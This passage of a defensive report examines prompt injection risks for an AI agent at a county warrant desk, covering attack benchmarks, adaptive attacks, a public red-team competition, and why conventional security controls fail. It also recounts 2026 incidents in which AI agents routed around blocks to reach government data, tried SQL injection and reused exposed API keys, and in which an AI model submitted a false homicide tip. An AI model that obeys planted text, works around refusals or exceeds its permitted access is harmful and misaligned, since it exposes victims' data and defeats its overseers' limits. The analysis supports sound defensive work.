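The attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when the planted text used the right names for the model and its user, but in only 23.2% when it got the user's name wrong. Attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, while no attack achieved one travel goal that required two unrelated actions.

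Researchers have since extended AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has over 900 combinations of task and attack. The paper also describes a useful control, which gives the agent the attacker's goal as a normal request to test whether the agent can achieve it at all. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo to examine whether comparisons between 13 models still hold when the attack arrives by a different route.

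### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

A fixed list of attacks is easy to run, but a real attacker would rewrite a text that failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In one method, a model proposes variants of a hostile text, software tries them on the defended system and scores the results, and the next round starts from the best variants. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 people.

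In one set of tests, attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most of the defences had originally reported rates near zero. Against one model specially trained to resist injection, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adapted ones 96%. The training had apparently taught the model to resist attacks like the ones it had already seen.

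The attackers in these tests had more help than someone submitting a tip through a form would have. Against some defences, the attack software received the defence's confidence score after every try, and the researchers deliberately allowed plenty of computing power. The 90% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often attacks on a warrant desk would succeed. But people also did well with limited feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

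In 2026, a commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic approval setting found no successful attacks, but a researcher's targeted attack later worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample, according to Heaton (2026) in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*.

### A public competition

Competitions let many people adapt their attacks at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI developers.

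In most of the 41 scenarios, participants had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. This closely resembles an agent leaving a warrant match out of its answer to an officer.

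Attacks succeeded against every model tested, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models from the same developers have since superseded both. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The overall success rate was highest against agents that work through tools, as the county agent does, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents that operate a screen and 2.51% for coding agents.

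Participants could try a text on the agent several times before submitting it to the judges, and the published rates include every try. Successful attacks were about 3% of all tries but nearly 13% of the 67,634 submissions.

Participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew which tool call they had to produce, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could send a second message after seeing the agent's reply might do better, but the competition did not test that.

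The researchers also tested whether attacks that worked on one model would work on others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. An outsider cannot easily get hold of a police product, but he could develop an attack text against a strong public model and have a fair chance that it would also work on the model inside the product.

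### Figures for the models of 2026

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's tests. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 separates its prompt injection results by type of agent. VentureBeat noted in its coverage of the card for the previous model, Opus 4.8, that other developers do not do this. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

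| Type of agent | Attempts per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Operates a computer screen | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Uses a web browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

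The rows come from different tests, so they do not show which kind of agent is safest. An automated tool from Gray Swan attacked the coding and screen agents, while professional testers attacked the browser agent. All three agents had a detector that inspected tool results before the model acted on them, but the browser agent also had a second program that could block dangerous tool calls.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the browser agent is immune. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, the result would be statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. Real attackers may succeed more often because they don't choose their scenarios at random.

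Safeguards can affect how often attacks succeed more than the choice of model does. In the browser test, attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. A police vendor that builds its own agent on a commercial model may not get the safeguards that the model's developer uses in its own products, so a sheriff would need to ask which results apply to the vendor's agent.

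Anthropic also ran attacks from an earlier competition against its own and other companies' models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 97.13% against planted instructions and 99.99% against direct ones. If the first score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about 3% succeeded. OpenAI used its own test, so this result cannot be compared with Anthropic's figures.

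The newest independent figures come from a public tracker that Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, on the tracker's prompt injection test, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. iAfrica also reports that open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. An agency that chose an open-weight model to keep its data on site could therefore get one that is much easier to hijack.

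Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also does private testing for AI developers. Many of the other figures here also rely on its competition or its attack tool, so the evidence depends heavily on one company's idea of a realistic attack. PromptArmor, another security vendor, uses longer office tasks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker records a 2.5% success rate against that model.

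### What repeated attempts add

An attacker with a tip form can keep trying, just as the clerk could keep rewording her request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

At one tip a night, the attacker would reach even odds after about ten weeks.

Since real attempts are not independent, the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which one strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% of the time and 100 attempts 63% of the time. With independent attempts, the last figure would have been about 99%. The same comparison works for some of the results in Anthropic's card:

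| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 5 writing code | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5 operating a screen | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The measured figures are lower mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the screen test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was roughly 7.5%. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

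An average success rate of 1% is only partly reassuring. If half of all warrant desks had an agent that never fell for a certain kind of attack, and the other half had one that fell for it 2% of the time, the average would be 1%. After 100 attempts at each desk, an attacker would have succeeded at least once at about 87% of the vulnerable desks, or about 43% of all desks. A sheriff who knew only the average could not tell which kind of agent his desk had.

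The attempts may also be near copies of each other. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks that differed by only a few words and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated, and describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A county that sees a thousand copies of one attack fail learns little about whether a different one would succeed.

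An attacker who learns from his failures could succeed more often than the formula predicts, because his later attempts would be better than his first. He learns most if the agent replies to him, as an agent at a warrant desk might by email. A tip form that sends no reply would give him little to learn from.

### Coding editors with broad permissions

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools whose agents can run commands on the programmer's computer. The researchers let the agents run every command without asking for approval. They say programmers frequently use this setting, but it gives an agent far more freedom than a warrant desk should allow.

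Researchers wrote 314 hostile texts, each using neutral technical language to describe an action such as searching for passwords or creating a user account. They planted these in rule files, which programmers download to tell an agent how to write code. They then asked the agent to reorganise a project and logged every command it executed across 2,826 runs.

Cursor in its automatic mode carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. The lowest rate for any combination of tool and model was 41.1%, for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts to access credentials succeeded in 68.2% of Cursor's runs. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a matching command, even if the command did not finish. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had run to completion.

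A county cannot apply these rates directly to its tip form. An agent is supposed to follow a rule file, so the file is more like the sheriff's written procedures than a stranger's tip. The models also date from May 2025. Every agent had full permissions, so the study cannot show how much narrower permissions would have helped. Success also depended on how the hostile action was worded. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, one wording succeeded 17 times and another never did.

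The study is more informative about what agents do once hijacked. Most of the attack texts described only a goal, and the agents worked out the commands themselves. In one run, Cursor began searching the whole computer for cloud credentials, then narrowed the search to the folders where they were likely to be. An attacker may therefore not need to know how a sheriff's records are organised, because the agent can find them itself.

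### What the tests do not measure

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. A 1% rate doesn't mean that one tip in a hundred will hijack the model, because nearly all tips are presumably harmless. To estimate how often a warrant desk would suffer a successful attack, a county would also need to know how many people try, how often and with what skill, which none of these tests measures.

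Most of the tests concern planted commands. In the agent data injection study described earlier, false records worked far more often than commands against the same agent, so a model that resists commands very well could still treat a forged message from a neighbouring sheriff as real. The competition allowed only one turn after the planted text, so it did not test slower attacks, in which a suspect's words stay in an incident report for years before taking effect. A clerk who misleads the agent about her reasons for a request is attempting a jailbreak, which needs separate tests.

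The tests also give little evidence of whether the people around the agent would notice an odd search. A single successful attack at a warrant desk could give a violent man his former partner's address, a more serious harm than the misfiled calendar entry that might count as a success in a test.

None of these tests uses a police or court system. AgentDojo covers offices, messaging, travel and banking, and the competition's tool scenarios cover shopping, healthcare, finance, home automation and software development. A test for a warrant desk would need its own attack goals, such as getting the agent to skip a warrant search or leave a caution out of a summary. A check for forbidden tool calls would miss both of these. The test would also have to run on the vendor's finished product, with the county's tools, permissions and safeguards.

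## What has happened so far in government and police systems

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a prompt injection attack on an AI agent connected to a criminal-records or warrant database. Such an attack requires an outsider who plants text, an agent that acts on it, and criminal records the agent can access. Incidents in 2026 had only some of these features.

| Incident in 2026 | Outside attacker? | Did an AI agent act? | Criminal records involved? |
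|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected breach of NCIC, November | Apparently | No report suggests it | Yes, to an unknown extent |
| Agents on Australian, US and Canadian government websites | No sign of one | Yes | No sign of any |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July | No | Yes, it wrote the tip | No |

Attackers have also used AI agents as tools, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes further operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals used Claude. The attacker gives the agent its task in these cases, unlike in prompt injection, where the agent is working for the victim.

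### The suspected breach of NCIC

On Friday 20 November, CNN (2026), citing two people briefed on the FBI's investigation, reported that hackers had apparently broken into NCIC. Tucker, in *Source*, confirmed the story for the Associated Press the next day, citing one anonymous source. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Investigates Reported Breach of NCIC Crime Database* (2026) relays a Fox News report, based on three sources, that the FBI was still trying to find out how the intruders got in. Some of these sources may be the same people, so the three reports may not be independent.

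President Trump said that weekend that he had just heard about the hack and that it was "not good". On 24 November the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed an active investigation but would not say who was responsible or what they had obtained (Starks, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*, 2026). Late that month, officials still had not said what data the breach exposed, and no source had attributed it to a particular group (Computer Crime Research Center, *String of US Federal Breaches Widens*, 2026).

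The date of the intrusion is also uncertain. CNN's account implies that FBI officials knew of it by Thursday 19 November. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) dates the attack to that day. *FBI's criminal database hacked over the weekend* (WFTV, 2026), citing ABC, dates it to the weekend, which is hard to reconcile with CNN's story on the Friday.

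The risk to officers depends largely on whether the intruders could change records as well as read them. WPXI's *FBI investigates apparent hack of law enforcement database* (2026) reports that a former FBI official raised this worry with CNN, and the FBI has declined to say whether the intrusion affected the data's integrity. Hit confirmation would not reveal a deleted warrant. Read access alone could also do serious harm, because NCIC holds protection orders as well as warrants, and an intruder might learn who is wanted or who has sought protection from whom.

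None of these reports mentions an AI agent, so the NCIC breach is not evidence that anyone has attacked an AI agent used by police. Outsiders can't rule that out while the entry point is unknown, but a stolen password or an unpatched server would explain the breach just as well. When the hacking group ShinyHunters attacked the FBI's jobs site in September, it claimed to have used an unpatched flaw in ordinary business software.

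### Agents that worked around a refusal

In other cases, AI agents entered or probed government systems with no sign that an outsider had told them to. Much of the evidence comes from Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines records from a free service that scans web addresses for security problems. Agents had used the service to reach pages they could not open directly.

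One of their targets was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that publishes health statistics. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) describes what happened there on 20 and 21 June:

1. The agents tried to retrieve a data file and could not.
2. They probed the site for weaknesses, but its firewall blocked them.
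3. They fetched the file from the institute's pre-production server, the kind of machine on which staff test changes before publishing them.

The file was public, but the agents bypassed the site's controls against automated visitors while doing an ordinary data retrieval task. In May, they had probed a university library and a public data service in much the same way, apparently without success.

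A breach of an Australian Medicare portal, also in June, may have been more serious. Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website* reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal and accessed files. This seems to be the same case. The article does not name the portal, describe the files or explain how the agent got in, so readers cannot tell from it whether the agent obtained private health records or more public statistics.

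*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, which Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published a week after their first report, describes two failed hacking attempts. One targeted the US Department of Education's civil rights data site with SQL injection, in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text. The other targeted Library and Archives Canada. According to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*, the archive received hundreds of requests from agents apparently looking for historical records. Some requests contained SQL injection, and others tried to switch on a debugging mode.

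Agents also probed websites of the White House, the Department of Justice and agencies in five states. *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the agents reused exposed API keys at the Census Bureau. An API key is a credential for a program, so this incident is the most similar of these to the credential misuse described earlier. Cable and colleagues found no case of the agents obtaining non-public information, and Canada's cyber agency saw no sign of a compromise.

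The researchers linked some of this activity to groups of agents that OpenAI had acknowledged as its own, but they would not attribute all of it to the company. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents behaved unexpectedly on several US government sites and says it found no evidence that they reached non-public information. Digital Trends paraphrased the company's explanation as routine tasks going beyond limits that nobody had set clearly enough.

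When these agents met an error or a block, they tried another route to the same data. Some of their requests were surely unauthorised, but this is not prompt injection, because nobody is known to have planted instructions in the text they read. A filter for hostile instructions would have found nothing to remove.

These cases matter to a warrant desk because an agent may try every route its access allows. Suppose a deputy asks the county agent for a sealed juvenile file and the records system refuses. The agent might find the same file in a test copy of the system that a contractor filled with real cases and forgot to lock. The deputy did not ask it to look elsewhere, and no outsider was involved, but the agent would still have disclosed a sealed record. The county agent has only four tools, so it would have far fewer routes to try than an agent that can send requests to any website. The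 county would still need to know everything the agent's service account could open, including systems that nobody meant it to use.

### A false tip written by an AI model

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to the company's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms in general.

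Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and that it remembered someone matching the description near a street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch. According to Reporter.gr's Greek news report *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, it left the name and contact fields blank, so nobody could have replied.

Claude's false homicide tip to a Philadelphia police website went to spam and never reached the unit that vets tips, the police told CBS News in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, stopped the automated test, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip until then, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026),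 published in the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before doing so. The company says it is changing its training and now has tools that detect and block such actions.

Officials have not explained why the tip went to spam. The filter may have reacted to the blank fields or to something else, so the incident does not show that it can detect machine-written text. A tip line for anonymous witnesses cannot discard every message without a name, and an attacker could fill in false details anyway.

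The tip contained no planted instructions, and none of the reports suggests that an AI agent reads submissions to the form. But the incident shows that a model can find a public police form, write a plausible message from details on the page, and submit it without a person directing it. That would be the first step in an automated attack on the county agent. At one tip a night, the attacker in the earlier calculation needed about ten weeks to reach even odds. A program could send that many differently worded tips in an evening, unless the form limited how many it accepted.

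### Why nobody has documented a case

The simplest explanation is that there are few agents to attack. None of the police products described earlier is confirmed to include an agent that queries NCIC, and the immigration agency's tip tool cannot search for anyone. There is no public count of police agents that can read both text from outsiders and criminal records. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* lists malicious prompt injection among the risks of agents and warns about giving them broad access to government systems, but this is not evidence that an attack has occurred.

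Poor detection could also explain much of this. Anthropic took 72 days to discover what its own model had done in a test, and the police learned of it 81 days after the tip arrived. Cable and colleagues did not find activity from March until September, when they searched the public records of a service the agents happened to use. They caution that agents may have succeeded through private scans or other routes that left nothing in those records. An attacker at a warrant desk would have more reason to hide than these agents did, and the log would show the attacker's searches as valid queries.

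Whether agencies have kept incidents secret is harder to assess. Nearly everything the public knows about the NCIC breach came from anonymous sources, and the FBI may never explain how the intruders got in. A sheriff's office that discovered a hijacked agent could truthfully announce "unauthorised access" without mentioning AI. The Philadelphia police published their account before Anthropic published its own, but they had lost no data and could blame an outside company. A department whose own agent had disclosed a victim's address would have far more reason to keep quiet.

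The difficulty of these attacks probably explains less. EchoLeak and the attacks on Salesforce's agents worked on finished commercial products, and people in public competitions have found successful attacks against even the most resistant models. An outsider may struggle with an unfamiliar police product, but may not need to attack one. According to Greig, a ransomware attack in August hit a computer system at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives that held information about targets of investigations. Other people have asked an officer to run a search. A criminal group with these options has little reason to develop a new kind of attack until the older methods become harder.

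Invented numbers can show how little the absence of a case proves. Suppose 20 agencies had agents like the county's, one in ten of them faced a serious attack each year, and half of those attacks succeeded. One agency a year would then suffer a successful attack. If agencies noticed a fifth of these attacks and disclosed half of those they noticed, the expected number of public cases would be

20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year.

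An attacker would succeed somewhere every year, but the public would hear of about one case a decade. With 200 such agencies and the same rates, the public would hear of about one case a year, and several years without one would be some evidence that attacks were rarer or harder than assumed.

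## Why conventional security controls do not stop these attacks

Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old, but according to David C, the same remedy does not exist for prompt injection. The two attacks look similar because in both, an outsider's text ends up working as an instruction. David C considers the comparison dangerous and has noticed that many people with experience in web security make it.

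### How a parameterised query keeps data apart from commands

Suppose a records system has a search box for surnames, and its badly written software pastes whatever the clerk types into the middle of a database command, then sends the whole command to the database as one piece of text. Someone who types the right punctuation after a surname can mark the end of the name, and the database then treats anything typed after that as part of the command. If the added text is a condition that is always true, the database returns everyone's record.

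A parameterised query prevents this in three steps:

1. The programmer writes the whole command in advance, with a question mark where the surname will go: SELECT address FROM people WHERE surname = ?
2. The database works out what the command does while that place is still empty.
3. The software sends the surname separately. The database compares it with the stored surnames and never runs any part of it.

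The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, describes an attack on such a query. The database looks for a user whose name is the entire hostile text, and presumably finds nobody. Rewording the attack doesn't help, because the protection doesn't depend on recognising it. OWASP strongly discourages an alternative called escaping, in which software neutralises dangerous characters before they reach the database, because OWASP cannot guarantee that escaping stops every attack.

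A language model receives the sheriff's rules and the tip as one sequence of tokens, so it has no separate slot for data as a parameterised query does. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". Labels, training and filters are more like escaping than a parameterised query, because their protection depends on how well the model or filter recognises what it is reading. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved in the way SQL injection was. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of several such methods and also concludes that they reduce the risk but are not a general solution.

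The county agent also has to act on what a tip means, because the tip determines whom it searches for, whereas a database only has to compare a surname with other surnames. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a definition of security that allows for this. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if an attacker using prompt injection cannot distinguish any two versions of the private data that he could not also distinguish using the reference agent.

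Suppose a woman lives on either Mill Lane or Church Street, and her former partner sends the agent a hostile tip. The reference agent would send him nothing in either case, so he could not learn which street she lives on. The real agent fails the test if it emails him her address. The ordinary controls in a sheriff's office don't compare what the two agents reveal. They check things like whether an account is valid and a query is well formed, and a hijacked agent can pass those checks.

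### Connections, logins and roles

In the full attack, the county agent reads the man's tip overnight, uses its service account to search local records for the woman, and emails him the result. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, explains in its guide *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals* that traditional security concentrates on preventing unauthorised access, whereas prompt injection misuses access that a system already has.

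Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, so it protects the records if someone steals a disk or taps the line to the state. But during the attack, the records system decrypts the woman's report for the service account, as it does for any permitted search. Encrypting the email would hide her address from other people, but the man could still read it.

Network isolation limits which machines can connect to each other. The records server refuses connections from the internet, so the man cannot query it himself. But the records server and the mail server both have to accept connections from the agent's server, so the firewall registers only permitted connections. Isolation still closes routes that the agent doesn't need. If the agent's server can reach only the few systems behind its tools, a hijacked agent cannot search for a forgotten test server, as the agents in Australia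 did.

The list of permitted destinations still needs care, because in both EchoLeak and a demonstration that Help Net Security describes, the data left through an address that the software already allowed.

Multi-factor authentication requires a person to provide something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. The man never logs in, so he never faces this check. The agent's service account relies on a stored credential because nobody is there to enter a code when the agent starts work overnight. During the day, a deputy might pass the check at eight and ask the agent about a tip at ten. The software has already confirmed who she is, and hostile text entering the context doesn't trigger a new check. Multi-factor authentication is much more effective against an outsider who tries to jailbreak the agent using a deputy's stolen password, because the password alone would not let him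 in.

Role-based access control gives each job a set of permissions. The agent's role includes searching local records by name, and the records system checks that role but not the reason for a search. It therefore allows the search for the woman just as it allows the search for the wanted man.

Some systems also check an agent's permissions once at start-up and then keep relying on the result. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns about this. Checking before every search would catch a permission that the county has since withdrawn, but it would not stop this search, because the agent still has permission.

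Roles are still useful as an outer limit on what an agent can do. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends combining them with narrowly defined permissions for particular actions. The county agent's restriction to inquiries is a limit of this kind, and it applies whatever a tip contains.

### Vetting and training

A background check looks for reasons to distrust a person, but the man who sent the tip is not an employee, and no employee reads it before the agent does. The county can't usefully vet the agent in the same way, because months of good work reveal little about what it will do with a text it has never read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, because it has legitimate access and appears to work normally.

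Security training teaches people to be suspicious of unexpected messages, but in these attacks the agent opens the message. Help Net Security reports that the Center for Internet Security advises teaching staff to recognise malicious prompts, among other measures. That could help a deputy who reads a document before giving it to the agent, unless the attacker has hidden the text from human readers, as the job candidate did with the line in his CV.

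Training probably helps more after an attack than before one. A sergeant who knows that outsiders can manipulate the agent may ask why it searched for a woman who had nothing to do with the wanted man. Training can also stop staff from pasting passwords into a chat. It would do little about the dishonest clerk, who already knows that her search is forbidden.

### What goes in and what comes out

Input validation checks whether data has the expected format. The tip form can reject a file of the wrong type or a message of 50,000 words, but the hostile tip is of ordinary length and written in ordinary English. Software can't check a tip against a fixed format, as it can a warrant number, because the form exists so that people can describe things in their own words.

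The software can also validate the tool calls that follow, but the woman's name would pass because it is a valid name, just as the attacker's account number in the mock payment was correctly formatted.

Some products filter for phrases known from earlier attacks. David C advises against relying on this, since an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. A test that Mellafe Zuvic summarises suggests that wording greatly affects whether an attack works. Researchers planted either a crude command or text that presented the same action as necessary for the user's task. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, never attempted the forbidden action after the crude command but did so 57.1% of the time after the second kind of text. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. A filter that catches only crude commands would therefore stop the attacks that were least likely to work.

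Data-loss prevention software blocks outgoing messages that contain protected information, such as a social security number or a document marked confidential. The email to the man contains a name and a street address. The warrant desk sends identifying details to other agencies every day, so a rule that blocked every address would also block its legitimate messages.

A rule about recipients would do better. Software that holds back any message sending record data to a personal email account would stop this attack, whatever the tip said, provided it covers the agent's email as well as the staff's. This is perhaps the ordinary control most likely to stop the theft. Like a list of approved recipients, however, it would not stop the agent from putting too much into a reply to a neighbouring sheriff.

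Conventional security controls may miss data that a hijacked agent sends out through its encrypted connection to the language model's provider. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes this attack by an agent that has valid credentials. Data-loss prevention and intrusion detection tools have difficulty interpreting the traffic, and the county cannot simply block it if its model runs in the provider's cloud.

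### Logs, patches and penetration tests

An audit log records which account did what and when. The morning after the attack, the county's logs contain two successful searches by the service account and an email from the desk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case, in which an attacker uses a purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the logs "appear legitimate", which delays detection.

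Tracing the search back to the tip requires the agent's stored context, and the relevant part takes work to find because agents produce long, repetitive logs. Running the same tip again may not confirm the cause, since a model can respond differently to identical text.

The agent must not be able to alter the logs either. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend keeping agents in a separate environment without write access to logs.

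A patch corrects a program that does something its developers did not intend, but in the attack on the warrant desk, the form, the records system and the mail server all work as designed. Vendors can still block particular attack routes. After GeminiJack, Google separated its enterprise search from another product. In July 2025 an update to Amazon's coding agent Q contained a prompt telling the agent to delete files and cloud data, and Help Net Security reports that Amazon issued a patch two days later. A county should install such patches promptly, but they will not protect it from the next hostile tip.

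In a penetration test, a county hires people to attack its systems and report what they find. Website testers traditionally look for faults such as weak passwords and SQL injection. They could correctly pass the tip form, because it stores hostile text safely. They would find the agent's weakness only if they submitted tips aimed at it and checked what the agent did with them overnight.

Even a test designed for agents gives less assurance than a test of ordinary software. Mellafe Zuvic built a program that checks an agent's payments against fixed limits, and his tests found that an early version accepted an amount labelled "not a number" because a simple comparison with the limit did not reject it. Correcting the comparison removed the fault. But if a model obeys hostile instructions in a tip and the developer retrains it, repeating the test shows only that the same wording no longer works.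 The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that small changes in meaning can alter the results of current evaluations, which only partly cover real conditions. They consider it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably with such methods.

### An agent inside the department's firewall

Some vendors run the agent on the police department's own computers. TRULEO says that all its agents run this way in "CJIS-compliant environments", that data stays under the department's control, and that the system keeps full audit logs. A buyer might conclude that outsiders cannot reach such an agent.

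Local hosting keeps case details from the companies that run public AI tools. Coleman, in *Shadow AI risks in policing*, warns that officers who paste case details into these tools may give names and addresses to a company that keeps them and uses them to improve its models. With local hosting, the department can also monitor the agent's traffic on its own network, which it could not have done in a case like ShadowLeak, where the data left from the provider's servers.

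A local agent still reads what outsiders write. TRULEO's list of tasks includes analysing open-source intelligence and jail calls. Suspects write social media posts, and prisoners often know that the jail records their calls. The firewall lets this material through because investigators want it, and the records an attacker wants are already inside. The company describes no attack on its product, and its announcement doesn't mention prompt injection.

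If a local agent had no email, web access or other way to send data out, an outsider could not use it to steal an address. Removing those channels could give an agent in a vendor's cloud much of the same protection. A local agent with email is as exposed to the hostile tip as the county agent is.

Hosting can also affect which model the department uses, because a modest server may only be able to run a small one. In a comparison of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic cites, 12 cheaper models attempted the attacker's action in 60.3% of cases on average, against 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Both groups included models that did very badly, and the comparison grouped models by price, not by where they run. It is therefore only a reason to ask the vendor which model the system uses and how that model performed under attack.

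### Failures in principle and failures in practice

Some of these controls fail because someone applied them badly. Cline's staff, for instance, revoked the wrong token, which more careful work would have prevented. Others fail even when applied correctly, because the conditions they check for are met during the attack. The account is valid and the connection is permitted, so a better version of the same control would not help. The table shows which controls fail in each way for the hostile tip.

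| Control | If the county applies it well, does it stop the attack? | A mistake that makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | No. The agent may read the decrypted record | The key is in a file that the agent can open |
| Network isolation | Only if the agent has no way to send data to the attacker | The permitted sites include one where anyone can publish |
| Multi-factor authentication | No. The attacker never logs in | Staff can reach the agent with a password alone |
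| Role-based access | Only if the role excludes the information he wants | The system checks the role once and never again |
| Vetting and training | No. No employee takes part | Staff treat the agent's summaries as verified |
| Input validation | Occasionally, if a filter recognises the text | The filter looks only for familiar phrases |
| Data-loss prevention | Yes, if it holds record data sent to unknown recipients | It examines the staff's email but not the agent's |
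| Audit logs | No, but they help afterwards | The agent can delete them, or they omit its context |
| Patching | Only if the attack needs a flaw that the patch closes | The county installs patches months late |
| Penetration tests | No, but they can reveal the weakness beforehand | The testers never write a tip for the agent to read |

The controls that might stop the theft restrict what the agent can reach or where it can send data. They work the same way whether or not the model has been fooled, so David C advises developers to put more effort into them than into keeping hostile text away from the model.

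### Limiting the damage

A single security control is not usually expected to stop every attack. Even for SQL injection, OWASP recommends combining parameterised queries with least privilege, which gives each account only the access its task needs. One reason also applies directly to agents. An attacker can replace a permitted value with one that the application is allowed to see but he is not. The search for the woman follows this pattern. The agent may well send her name to the database in a correctly parameterised query, and the database will return her record.

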